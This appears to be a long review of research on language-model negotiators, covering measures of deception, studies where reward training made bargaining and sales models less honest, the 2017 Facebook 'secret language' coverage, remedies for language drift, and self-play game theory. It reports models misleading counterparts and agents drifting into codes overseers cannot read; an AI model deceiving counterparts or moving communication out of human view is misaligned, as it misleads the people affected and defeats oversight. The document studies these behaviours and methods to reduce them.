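Abdulhai and colleagues measured deception by its effect on the listener. They tested the measure on the books, hats and balls game and on three other tasks, in which a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advises a patient, and a charity worker asks for a donation. One language model played the speaker and another played a trusting listener. A language model also estimated the listener's beliefs after each message.

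Their measure, belief misalignment, is

misalignment = (*D*ₑₙ𝒹 − *D*ₛₜₐᵣₜ) ÷ *n*

where *D* is the total distance between the listener's beliefs and the truth, and *n* is the number of messages the speaker sent. In one example, a buyer starts out wrong about two of a house's five features. An honest seller corrects both in three messages, so the score is (0 − 2) ÷ 3, or about −0.67. A positive score means that the listener ended up further from the truth. A measure that counted every change of belief would make this honest seller look deceptive.

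To find out which measure best matched human judgment, 20 people rated 60 of the dialogues for deceptiveness. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment and at 0.67 with a count of the messages that a language model classified as deceptive.

The measure depends on accurate estimates of belief, and in one of the paper's own examples the estimates seem wrong. A charity worker says nothing false but leaves out the charity's weak points, and the dialogue scores 0.25. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute the score to the omission, but the donor already held the two rosy false beliefs in question before the conversation began. The score rises because, according to the estimates, the donor comes to believe that the charity has high running costs and stops believing in a planned kitchen that the worker has described throughout. Both changes look more like mistakes by the model that estimated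 the beliefs than effects of what the worker left out.

In the books, hats and balls game, the judging model labeled 39.5% of the speakers' messages deceptive, the highest figure of the four tasks, but belief misalignment averaged 0.36, the lowest of the four. The speakers apparently said many misleading things without changing the listener's beliefs much.

Those averages are on a scale that Abdulhai and colleagues adjusted to run from 0 to 1. The raw scores can be negative, so 0 on the adjusted scale probably stands for a speaker who made the listener's beliefs much more accurate, and "no effect" lies somewhere above it. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for saying how much any one model deceives. These are the results for the game when the instructions did not mention deception:

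| Model | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 |
| Gemma 2 27B, instruction-tuned | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.16 |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 0.11 |

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Abdulhai and colleagues write that instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests, often increased deception in strategic tasks, including this game. Their figures support this for the house showing, where the larger Llama model's score rose from 0.20 to 0.67. In the bargaining game, however, instruction tuning halved the smaller Llama model's score and left the larger one's unchanged.

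Models also became more deceptive in the game when told to lie, but much less deceptive when told to maximise their points at all costs. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that a clear goal suppressed misleading talk, and add that most of the models played poorly and tended to reply literally. Models that bargain this badly may be unable to profit from a bluff.

Abdulhai and colleagues also tried to reduce deception through training, but only in the house-showing task. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning over whole conversations, rewarding lower belief misalignment. Its misalignment score was 0.11, 77.6% below the standard instruction-tuned version's 0.49. Its average task reward was also about a quarter lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53, although they report no significant sacrifice in task performance. Training the model to imitate a filtered set of dialogues,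 which takes less compute, brought misalignment down to 0.25 and kept the reward at 0.52.

### Whether training for reward makes models less honest

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) come closest to the missing comparison in *Used Car Salesbots?*, a study of price bargaining. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of one language model, Qwen3-8B, to capture as much of the surplus as possible, then ran the trained and untrained versions on identical scenarios. Another model rated how truthfully each bargainer spoke about its own price limit, on a scale where 0 meant outright lies, 2 meant withholding information without lying, and 4 meant full openness at its own expense.

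Training the buyer lowered the agreed price by 45% of the surplus and the buyer's honesty by 0.35 points. Training the seller raised the price by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the algorithm, and lowered honesty by up to 0.72 points. The reward included no term for honesty or deception. Since both versions started from the same model and faced the same scenarios, these results are good evidence that reward can make a bargainer less honest.

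There are two reasons for caution. First, the trained seller's counterpart was a weak bargainer, and with one of the algorithms the average price was above the most the buyer should have paid. Second, a judge who reads the whole conversation might give a bargainer a lower honesty rating for its offers as well as its words. In a sample conversation from a model trained in both roles, the messages were almost as bland as before training, and only the offers had become more extreme.

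Models were not very honest even without bargaining training. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested five such models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. When only one side knew both price limits, that side's honesty score averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to "misleading but technically true". This fits the idea that models learn to bluff from human text, although commercial models have also had other kinds of reward training.

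Despite its misleading talk, the better-informed side got only 28% to 42% of the surplus, because it tended to give in to the other side's ambitious offers. Many of these attempts to mislead might therefore not count as deception under the functional definition, which requires that the speaker benefit. In the business-school exercises of Zhu and colleagues, however, models that lied more than their counterparts got slightly larger shares.

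All the honesty ratings in the price-bargaining study concern claims about a bargainer's own limit, where negotiators conventionally accept bluffing. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examines false statements of fact. Two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon listings. For each product, 20 simulated customers compared two pitches, commented on them and chose one. The models were then trained on the pitches that most customers preferred, and in a second version they also learned to predict the comments. GPT-4o checked the trained models' pitches for claims that misrepresented the product. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the listing didn't mention silicone.

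| Model and training | Win rate against the untrained model | Pitches that misrepresent the product |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | – | 2.28% |
| Llama, preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Llama, preferred pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, untrained | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 50.1% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches and comments | 50.5% | 1.27% |

In their summary, El and Zou report a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. The 14.0% is a rise from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. Even this small rise is uncertain, because GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times and in two of those checks flagged 2.54% both before and after training. Qwen's misrepresentations increased more, but its pitches won hardly any more customers, so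 sales and misrepresentation did not rise together.

The effect on Llama was clearer with a second simulated audience, which El and Zou described by age, income and similar traits. Misrepresentation rose from 2.44% to 3.58% in the version that learned from comments, and every measurement after training was higher than every measurement before it. Results outside sales were mixed. In social media posts, training on comments from the first audience raised Qwen's rate of false information from 1.66% to 4.79% but lowered Llama's from 7.78% to 5.53%.

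El and Zou also showed people pairs of pitches, one from Llama before training and one from after. People preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, so the gain in persuasiveness extended beyond simulated customers. The test did not establish whether false claims contributed to the gain.

A model can also become more deceptive without any change to its parameters. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models competed for a client's contract, each with a private list of its real abilities and costs. Even when the instructions did not mention deception, between 84% and 94% of single-proposal sessions contained at least one falsehood. The models then reviewed a session and rewrote their own instructions. With deception allowed, Qwen3-Max-Preview raised its win rate from 12% to 56% and made more false claims. GPT-4o acted as both the client and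 the auditor that identified falsehoods, so the win rates and the falsehood counts both depend on one model's judgment.

None of these studies first checked that a model knew the truth, so some of the falsehoods they counted could be mistakes rather than lies. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) adds that check. It puts models in the role of a customer-service agent whose company would rather not pay what a customer is owed. Before the conversation, the model reads the policy and the customer's record and answers a neutral question about what the customer is entitled to. The researchers score a case for deception only if the model answers this question correctly.

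One study tested 18 models on 112 cases in areas such as refunds, deposits and insurance claims. When the instructions gave the model a business reason to deny the claim but never told it to lie, some models rarely made false statements, while others made them in several areas. Training that rewarded honesty reduced the lying. Training that rewarded the company's interests did not increase it by more than chance would explain, which conflicts with the result from price bargaining.

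## How the agents' English broke down, and how to prevent it

The most famous result of the 2017 project takes up one sentence of the paper. Lewis and colleagues explain that they froze the practice partner because the agents diverged from human language when both were allowed to learn. They give no example or measurement of the divergence. Facebook's announcement of June 14, 2017, adds only that the agents "developed their own language for negotiating". By the end of July, news sites in several countries were reporting that Facebook had shut down an AI for inventing a secret language.

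### Bob and Alice

The garbled dialogue that illustrated those reports seems to have first appeared in an *Atlantic* article by Adrienne LaFrance. The linguistics blog Language Log dates the article to June 20 in its post *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*. Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017) reproduces it in full.

Two agents, Bob and Alice, exchange twelve messages. Most of Alice's begin "balls have zero to me" and then repeat "to me" seven more times. Bob's are strings such as "i can i i everything else", followed by a row of full stops. LaFrance points out that Alice hardly moves from her first position. A Facebook spokesperson told LaFrance that conversations like this one sometimes still ended in a deal.

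It is unclear whether the messages meant anything. In an interview quoted by Snopes, Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, gave only a hypothetical example, in which an agent says "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, translates one of Bob's messages as "I'll have three, and you have everything else," without giving evidence for the translation.

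The repetition may have been filler. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) trained two translation programs to pass messages to each other and found that the sender tended to repeat the same word, because nothing in its reward encouraged it to end a message. Lewis and colleagues could have tested this simply in the Facebook agents by deleting some of Bob's repeated words and seeing whether the final deal changed, but they report no such test.

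### How a training change became a shutdown

BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, traced how the story spread. On July 14 *Fast Company*'s design site published two lines of the exchange, with quotations from Lewis and Batra, under a headline about whether people should stop AI from inventing languages. According to the article, Facebook had decided to make its agents speak plain English. The next day Elon Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilization, and ten days after that he argued publicly about it with Mark Zuckerberg.

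On July 29 the website Inquisitr linked the exchange to Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Tech Times followed on July 30, and an Indian news agency then passed the story to much of the Indian press. The agency reported that the incident happened a few days after the argument between Musk and Zuckerberg, although Facebook had described it in June.

Quartz quotes a headline from that week, "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language". The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) reports that an Australian television channel called the episode an "artificial intelligence emergency". Gizmodo found a British tabloid quoting a robotics professor who warned that similar technology "could be lethal" in military robots.

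Batra replied in a post on July 31, calling the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". He wrote that agents inventing their own languages was a well-established research topic with decades of publications. Lewis told Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project was still running. The team wanted agents that could talk to people, so when some experiments drifted from English, it stopped only those experiments, as researchers routinely do, and changed the training. The BBC published its own rebuttal, which The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) reported on August 2.

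Some of the corrections contained a smaller error. The Register blamed a software bug, and the *Fast Company* article blamed a programming mistake. According to Lewis, the program worked as written. The early experiments rewarded the agents for reaching their goal but not for using good English.

### Why nothing kept the agents speaking English

An agent's reward in these experiments was the value of its final deal, so its wording affected the reward only through the partner's response. If the partner is also learning, it can adapt to a strange phrase, and the agent then gets the same reward as it would for the normal one. Training then does not penalize small departures from English, so they can accumulate.

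A frozen partner makes drifting from English harder because it cannot learn a new code. Human partners would probably have a similar effect. In Pacific Standard's *Art(ificial Mastery) of the Deal*, Batra said that agents given thousands of practice sessions with humans would probably be no more likely to leave English than humans playing together.

*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) shows the problem in a game small enough to solve exactly. A speaker sees a triangle or a square and sends one of two messages, "push red" or "push blue". A listener, who cannot see the shape, then pushes a button. Both score a point if the listener pushes red for the triangle or blue for the square.

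Let *p* be the probability that the speaker names the correct button, and *q* the probability that the listener pushes the button named. Their chance of success is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

This equals 1 when *p* and *q* are both 1, meaning that both players use ordinary English. It also equals 1 when both are 0, so the players earn the same reward if "push red" means "push blue" to both of them.

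Which language the pair ends up with depends on where they start. Training changes *p* in proportion to *q* − ½, and *q* in proportion to *p* − ½. Suppose the listener leans towards English (*q* = 0.6) but the speaker is bad at the game (*p* = 0.3). The speaker improves slowly because *q* is only 0.1 above ½, while the listener gets worse twice as fast because *p* is 0.2 below ½. *q* falls below ½ before *p* can rise above it, and from then on the two agents reinforce each other's reversed meanings. Jacob and colleagues prove that this happens whenever *p* + *q* starts below 1.

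### Grammar, word meaning and shared usage

Gibberish is the easiest kind of drift to notice. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of drift, using a game with cartoon scenes of two children, Mike and Jenny. The speaker sees two pictures and describes one of them, the target. The listener sees the same two pictures and must pick the target from the description.

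Structural drift is the loss of grammar and fluency. One reward-trained speaker produced "it is camping camping" and went on repeating the last word. Researchers can detect this kind of drift automatically by checking how probable a message is under an ordinary language model.

Semantic drift is a change in what words mean. One speaker in the picture game used "tree" to mean the ground. In the translation experiment by Lee and colleagues, a sender used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 sentences whose correct translation contained "child", though no training example had linked the two words. To detect semantic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues used a model that estimates how probable a message is as a description of the target picture.

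Pragmatic drift is a change in how the two agents use a sentence that is still fluent and true. In one test the speaker described one of two pictures as "Mike has a hat", which was true of both. A person could only guess which picture it meant, but the listener that had trained with the speaker chose correctly. The agents had apparently come to use the sentence for something more specific, perhaps the colour of the hat or the brightness of the picture. Neither automatic check would detect this, so Lazaridou and colleagues compared how often the trained listener and human listeners picked the right picture.

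They isolated this kind of drift by limiting the speaker to captions that people had written for the target, so the grammar and word meanings were always correct. They then used the reward to adjust more parts of the two agents.

| Parts that learned from reward | Correct choices, trained listener | Correct choices, people |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of caption | 88% | 92% |
| Choice of caption and the speaker's image processing | 92% | 90% |
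| Choice of caption and both agents' image processing | 96% | 88% |

The agents understood each other better at each step, while people understood the speaker slightly less. The fall from 92% to 88% is small, and if each figure is based on 400 human guesses, as in the main experiment, it is close to what chance could produce. The widening gap between how well the trained listener and people understood the speaker is stronger evidence.

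In a negotiation, pragmatic drift could be harmful and hard to notice. Two agents that practised together might come to treat "I'd like the hat" as a sign that the speaker will give up the books. A person would take it as an ordinary request and respond accordingly.

### Freezing the partner and rehearsing human English

The 2017 researchers kept the partner model fixed and interleaved reward training with training to imitate human dialogues, but the agent's language still drifted slightly from what people write.

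Freezing the partner gives little protection on its own. The word-by-word agent that He and colleagues trained without the imitation updates ended up repeating three sentences. A frozen partner may respond well to a few stock phrases, and then training does little to make the agent say anything else.

In the picture game, Lazaridou and colleagues compared listeners that learned alongside the speaker with a fixed listener that had already learned from human captions. The fixed listener raised people's success with one reward-trained speaker from 69% to 75%, but success with another, which also imitated human captions during training, fell from 71% to 68%.

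Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, varied the weight given to imitation in the translation game that Lee and colleagues designed. With a low weight, the agents did well at the task but their English deteriorated. A higher weight stopped the deterioration but reduced the gain on the task.

The protection can also wear off. In a later experiment, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, 2020) trained for longer and saw the English collapse suddenly after about 150,000 steps, even though imitation was still part of the training. Giving imitation more weight only delayed the collapse. At about the same point, the parameter changes that would improve task performance began to oppose those that would improve imitation. The researchers suspect a mismatch in the data, because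 the human text came from transcribed talks and the task used picture captions, but they say the exact mechanism is unclear.

### Rewarding fluent English and checking its meaning

Lee and colleagues designed the translation game to measure drift directly. One agent translates a French caption into English, and another translates that English into German. The reward depends only on the German. The researchers can check at any time whether the first agent is still writing good English, because human English translations of the same captions exist.

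They scored both translations with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then added two terms to the sender's reward:

*R* = log *p*(German | message) + *β*₁ log *p*(message) + *β*₂ log *p*(picture | message)

The first term is the task reward, which is high when the second agent assigns high probability to the correct German translation. The second comes from a language model and is higher for text that looks like normal English. The third comes from a model that matches captions to pictures and is higher when the message fits the picture that the French caption describes. The *β*s weight the added terms.

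| Training | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second agent learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Task reward | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Task reward and pictures | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Task reward and language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Task reward, language model and pictures | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Training with the task reward alone raised the German score by 8 points but cut the English score by more than half. Adding the language model recovered most of the lost English score, and adding the pictures recovered more. When the language model had been trained on picture captions, the full combination reached an English score of 26.24, less than a point below the starting value.

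The German also improved with each added term, so there was no trade-off between good English and success in this game. Lee and colleagues suggest that the added terms narrowed the search to messages more likely to work.

One caption shows why the language model was not enough. The French describes an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. The sender trained on task reward alone wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table", then repeated "table" several times. With the language model added, the message was nearly normal English but left out the colour of the jacket. Its German translation lost the colour too, although the translation of the garbled message had kept it. Only the sender trained with both additions wrote a fluent sentence that included the colour.

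The language-model term also encourages stock phrases, because the most probable text gets the highest reward. The sender began adding quotation marks, which are common in ordinary text but rare in captions. Pictures corrected some of this, but they only help with meanings that a picture can show, and there is no obvious picture for the claim that a hat is worth more to the speaker than a book.

### Copying a teacher before it drifts

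Seeded iterated learning, the method that Lu and colleagues tested against interleaved imitation, needs neither pictures nor further human text after the initial training. It works in a cycle:

1. The program copies the current agent, the student, to make a teacher.
2. The teacher trains on task reward for a limited number of steps.
3. The teacher performs the task on many examples, which produces a set of messages.
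4. The student learns to imitate those messages and becomes the starting point for the next cycle.

The idea comes from research on how human languages change as each generation learns from the last. A learner with limited exposure picks up regular patterns more easily than odd exceptions. A student that imitates its teacher only briefly should therefore learn the teacher's better choices of what to say without copying every new quirk of wording.

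In a simpler game, where the sender names an object's five properties, Lu and colleagues found that a teacher trained too briefly had little to pass on to the student, while one trained too long had already drifted. When the student copied the teacher's full word probabilities instead of sample messages, its language got worse the longer it imitated, as the theory predicts.

In the translation game, unrestricted training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Some of the English loss came from overlong messages, but the score still fell by 6.0 points when message length was capped. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its starting level. Interleaved imitation could score up to 1.2 points higher than seeded iterated learning on English, but it then scored 0.9 to 3.6 points lower on German, depending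 on the weight.

The protection lasts only while the cycle continues. When Lu and colleagues stopped it after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and went on with ordinary reward training, the English score dropped sharply each time. The method also handled rare words poorly and sometimes produced grammatical captions with the wrong meaning. It can preserve the agent's original English but has no independent way to correct mistakes in it.

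Another weakness of the method is that the trained sender became worse at predicting what people would write, though its own sentences were good English. When Lu and colleagues gave it human translations, it assigned them lower probability than a sender trained with interleaved imitation did. That could be a serious loss for a negotiator that plans by simulating its counterpart's replies.

The supervised version adds human examples to the teacher's training. It avoided the late collapse seen with interleaved imitation and had the best English score of the methods tested. It predicted human translations better than the original version did, but not as well as interleaved imitation.

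### Choosing among a fixed model's sentences

Another approach keeps the reward from changing the language model at all. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a model to caption pictures, froze it, and had it produce 20 captions for each target. Reward training then adjusted only a separate component that chose among them. In the most successful version, this component estimated how likely a listener was to pick the target after each caption and combined that with the caption's probability under the frozen model.

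These results are for pairs of similar pictures, where random guessing is right half the time. The last row is the only one with reward training that could not change the speaker's wording.

| Speaker | Correct choices, trained listener | Correct choices, people |
|---|---|---|
| Invented language, no English training | 98% | 50% |
| Captioning model, no reward training | 77% | 78% |
| Reward training | 82% | 62% |
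| Reward training with a penalty for leaving the original model | 79% | 69% |
| Reward training with imitation, low weight | 94% | 71% |
| Reward training with imitation, high weight | 90% | 69% |
| Choosing among a frozen model's captions | 83% | 86% |

People did no better than chance with the speaker that did best with its own listener. They also did worse with every method that let the reward change the wording than with the captioning model that had no reward training. Those methods and the captioning model were tested with people in different sessions, so that comparison is imperfect. But the frozen captioning model and the version that chose among its captions were tested in the same session, and choosing raised people's success from 78% to 86%.

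Freezing the model that writes the sentences protects their grammar better than their meaning. One version of the speaker, which ignored how probable each caption was, chose "the tent is in the tree" for a tent on the ground. Because the speaker and listener learned together, they could also come to use even correct captions in ways only they understood. The approach also depends on the frozen model producing at least one useful sentence. Lazaridou and colleagues warn that a more general language model, which would know less about the situation, might produce 20 sentences, none of them useful.

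The 2017 agents follow the same principle when they use rollouts to choose among messages, since this doesn't change the network. The agent that used rollouts without reward training had the highest overall score against people.

### Training on many tasks

In the two-button game, Jacob and colleagues found a remedy that uses no model of English. They added a second speaker with the reverse task, which was to get the listener to push blue for the triangle and red for the square. Both speakers started identical and shared one listener.

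At first, the two speakers' effects on the listener cancel out, because the same habits that help in one task hurt in the other. Meanwhile, each speaker learns to use the words as the listener already understands them. Once both do, success in either task rewards the listener for keeping the original meanings. Jacob and colleagues prove that a listener that starts with *q* above one half never drifts to the reversed language, however badly the speakers start. The proof covers only agents with a single adjustable number each.

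They also tested the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which one agent gives orders such as "attack with dragon" and another controls the army. Both agents first learned from human games. The agent giving orders could choose only from the 500 most common human instructions, so its grammar couldn't drift, but the army controller could still drift in how it understood them. In the multitask version, the same army controller trained under three sets of rules, each of which made different units strong and had its own agent giving orders.

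| Training of the army controller | Wins with its own partner | Wins with a partner that only imitated people |
|---|---|---|
| One set of rules | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| One set of rules, three times the practice | 86.9% | 59.2% |
| Three sets of rules | 76.5% | 60.7% |

The agents in the last two rows had the same total practice. Those trained on one set of rules won more games with a familiar partner, while those trained on three did slightly better with a partner that used orders as people do. Every drop between the columns may be partly due to that partner giving worse orders.

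Jacob and colleagues therefore also checked whether the controller built the unit it was told to build. They added up the probabilities of building the wrong unit across all unit types. Multitask training cut this measure of drift by about a third, from 2.98 with one set of rules to 1.98 with three. The most affected order was "swordman", which the controller often treated as "spearman". Spearmen were slightly stronger under the original rules, so misunderstanding the order helped win games.

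A bargaining agent could likewise train on many value functions and many kinds of deal, but this variety helps only if a private meaning that works in one situation fails in another. The 2017 agents already trained on a wide range of item values and still drifted from English when both were learning.

### The divergence penalty

The remedy that became standard for training language models from human feedback is the penalty in Lazaridou and colleagues' table. It subtracts a cost from the reward when the model departs from its original way of writing:

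penalised reward = *r* − *β* log [*π*(*y*) ÷ *π*₀(*y*)]

Here *r* is the task reward, and *π*(*y*) and *π*₀(*y*) are the probabilities of message *y* under the model in training and the original model. The logarithm, averaged over messages from the model in training, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the two models differ. On average, the model in training receives the task reward minus *β* times this divergence.

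Suppose a negotiator can ask for the hats in plain English or in a garbled code. The original model used the plain sentence 1 time in 100 and the code 1 time in a million. Partway through training, the model uses each 5% of the time. The plain sentence leads to a deal worth 8 points, while the code leads to one worth 8.5 because the practice partner misreads it less often.

| *β* | Plain sentence | Garbled sentence |
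|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 8.50 |
| 0.05 | 8 − 0.05 × 1.61 = 7.92 | 8.5 − 0.05 × 10.82 = 7.96 |
| 0.5 | 8 − 0.5 × 1.61 = 7.20 | 8.5 − 0.5 × 10.82 = 3.09 |

With a weak penalty the garbled sentence still comes out ahead. With a strong one, the plain sentence wins easily.

The mathematics also shows how the penalty fills the gap in the task reward. The policy that maximises the penalised reward gives each message a probability proportional to

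*π*₀(*y*) × e^(*r* ÷ *β*)

If two messages earn the same reward, the second factor is the same for both, so their relative frequency stays as it was in the original model. A wording that people rarely use therefore stays rare unless it earns a higher reward. This also avoids the stock phrases that Lee and colleagues saw, because the model gains nothing by using the most common sentence more often than the original did.

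A high *β* also discourages useful new behaviour. If the original model gives in too easily, a firm counter-offer departs from its normal language, so the penalty applies to the firmness as well as to the wording.

In the picture game, the penalty greatly improved fluency. The average log-probability of a message under an ordinary language model rose from −442 to −11.75, close to the captioning model's −8.63. People's success at the game rose only from 62% to 69%. The penalty has little effect on pragmatic drift, because the original model already gave "Mike has a hat" a high probability.

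Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used the penalty in this form in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, combined it with continued training on ordinary text, much as the 2017 researchers had mixed in imitation. But *DAPO* (2025), a method for training models to reason at length, leaves the penalty out on the grounds that such models need to move far from where they started.

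### Mixed languages in reasoning models

A model can drift without a partner. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, learned to reason mainly through rewards for correct final answers, and its written reasoning sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one response. The same mechanism can explain this, because the model both writes the reasoning and reads it to produce an answer. Training changes how it does both, and the reward depends mainly on the answer.

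DeepSeek's training included a divergence penalty, but *β* was only 0.001. The company also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps. Updating the reference model in this way means the penalty limits how fast the language can change, but not how far it can eventually drift.

For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. For an English question, reasoning with 80 English words out of 100 would earn 0.8. In a test on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, consistency declined during training without this reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics results were about the same with the reward, and coding results were slightly worse.

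This reward depends only on which language a word belongs to. A model that wrote "punk" for "child" would lose no reward, because both words are English.

### Language models that talk to each other

The 2017 story resurfaced in early 2026 with Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents can post. Some agents appeared to ask for private channels or a secret language. Kahn points out that these were models whose parameters no longer changed, so they were not learning a code from reward as the Facebook agents had. They were more likely imitating science fiction and human posts, possibly including the 2017 coverage of the Facebook agents. One researcher traced two of the most widely shared screenshots to people marketing messaging apps for AI, and found that a third showed a post that did not exist.

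The risk is greater if models keep learning while they work together. Kahn thinks such agents might well develop ways of communicating that people would struggle to monitor. Lewis told Snopes in 2017 that invented languages were not dangerous in themselves, because the systems were still pursuing goals people had given them. But a person who supervises a negotiation needs to know what the agents are agreeing to, whatever their goals are.

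There is still little evidence from language models trained to bargain. A model that Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) trained on its own negotiations came to use a smaller vocabulary. The price bargainers that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained still wrote readable English in the sample conversation. This rules out a collapse of grammar there, but the agents could still have given ordinary phrases a private meaning. To check, a researcher would have to replace one agent with a person or a separately trained model and see whether the newcomer understood the messages in the same way.

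## Why practice against a copy gives no guarantee in bargaining

Agents that practise together can drift into a private language, but even if they kept to perfect English, there would be no guarantee that they could bargain well with new opponents. Programs that practised against themselves have beaten the best humans at chess, Go and two-player poker. Game theory explains why this works when one player's gain is the other's loss, but that is not true of bargaining.

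### The guarantee in zero-sum games

A game is zero-sum if whatever one player wins, the other loses. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every finite zero-sum game for two players has a value, *v*. The first player can secure an average score of at least *v*, and the second can hold the first to at most *v*. A player who uses an equilibrium strategy gets at least their side's value on average against any opponent.

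The reason takes only a few lines. Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be the first player's average score when the players use strategies *x* and *y*, so that the second player's score is −*u*(*x*, *y*). Suppose *x*\* and *y*\* are an equilibrium with value *v*. By definition, the second player can't gain by switching from *y*\* to some other strategy *y*. Since the second player gains only what the first player loses, no switch can lower the first player's score:

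*u*(*x*\*, *y*) ≥ *u*(*x*\*, *y*\*) = *v* for every *y*

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses among the three moves at random, with equal probability, breaks even on average against any opponent. This is true even against someone who always plays rock, so the strategy prevents losses on average but doesn't take advantage of weak opponents.

All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value, and their strategies are interchangeable. If two training runs reach different equilibria, an agent from one run still gets its full value against an agent from the other. A copy is therefore a good enough practice partner if training reaches an equilibrium.

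In large games, training against a copy only approximates an unbeatable strategy. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained without human games on a two-player, zero-sum version of the board game Diplomacy. DORA averaged 87% of the available score in 26 games against top human players, or 78% after an adjustment for luck. But when the researchers trained new opponents specifically to beat DORA, the best of them won 86% to 90% of their games against it.

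### Thirty-two equilibria and a ball

The proof fails in a general-sum game because it assumes that the second player's gain is the first player's loss. A counterpart who departs from the equilibrium may leave both sides worse off.

Suppose, for example, that an agent and a person are dividing three books, three hats and one ball. Each book is worth 1 point to the agent and 2 to the person, each hat is worth 2 to the agent and 1 to the person, and the ball is worth 1 to each. Of the 32 possible divisions, eight are Pareto-optimal.

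| Agent takes | Agent's points | Person's points | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Two books, all hats, the ball | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| One book, all hats, the ball | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| All hats, the ball | 7 | 6 | 42 |
| All hats | 6 | 7 | 42 |
| Two hats | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| One hat | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Because conflicting entries score zero, the agent and the person can each do no better than enter the division they expect the other to enter at the end. All 32 divisions are therefore equilibria of this last step, including the wasteful ones. Suppose both expect the agent to take the books and the ball and the person to take the hats. The agent scores 4 and the person scores 3. Trading the books for the hats would raise their scores to 7 and 6, but a player who enters that better division alone scores zero.

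Both players claiming everything is also an equilibrium, since both score zero and neither can do better by changing only their own entry. Against a counterpart who always claims the whole pool, every entry scores zero, so no strategy can guarantee more than zero against all possible counterparts, the same score as walking away.

Talking first can help the players agree on a division, but nothing they say is binding. An agent that never changes its demand can be in equilibrium with a counterpart that always gives in, much as the 2017 agents were with the imitator they practised on.

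The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose among efficient deals in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). From a few conditions, such as that the deal should waste nothing and should treat identical bargainers alike, he showed that the players should pick the deal with the largest product of gains over their walk-away values:

(*u*₁ − *b*₁) × (*u*₂ − *b*₂)

Here the walk-away values are zero, so the product is one score times the other. Maximizing it rules out the lopsided deals but leaves a tie at 42 between (7, 6) and (6, 7), which differ only in who gets the ball. Nash avoided such ties by letting bargainers agree on a lottery. Tossing a coin for the ball would give each player 6.5 points on average, for a product of 42.25. But the game has no lottery, and neither player could calculate the product because each player's values are hidden from the other.

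Suppose that one agent has learned in self-play that whoever prefers hats takes the ball, and another has learned that whoever prefers books takes it. Each makes an efficient deal with a copy of itself every time. If neither adapts when they meet, they always fail.

| Rule of the player who prefers hats | Rule of the player who prefers books | Entries for the ball | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hats side takes the ball | Hats side takes the ball | Match | 7 and 6 |
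| Books side takes the ball | Books side takes the ball | Match | 6 and 7 |
| Hats side takes the ball | Books side takes the ball | Both claim it | 0 and 0 |
| Books side takes the ball | Hats side takes the ball | Neither claims it | 0 and 0 |

Choosing at random doesn't help much. If each player claims the ball with probability 7/13, neither can gain by changing its own probability, so this is also an equilibrium. Their entries then match only about half the time, and each player averages 3.2 points.

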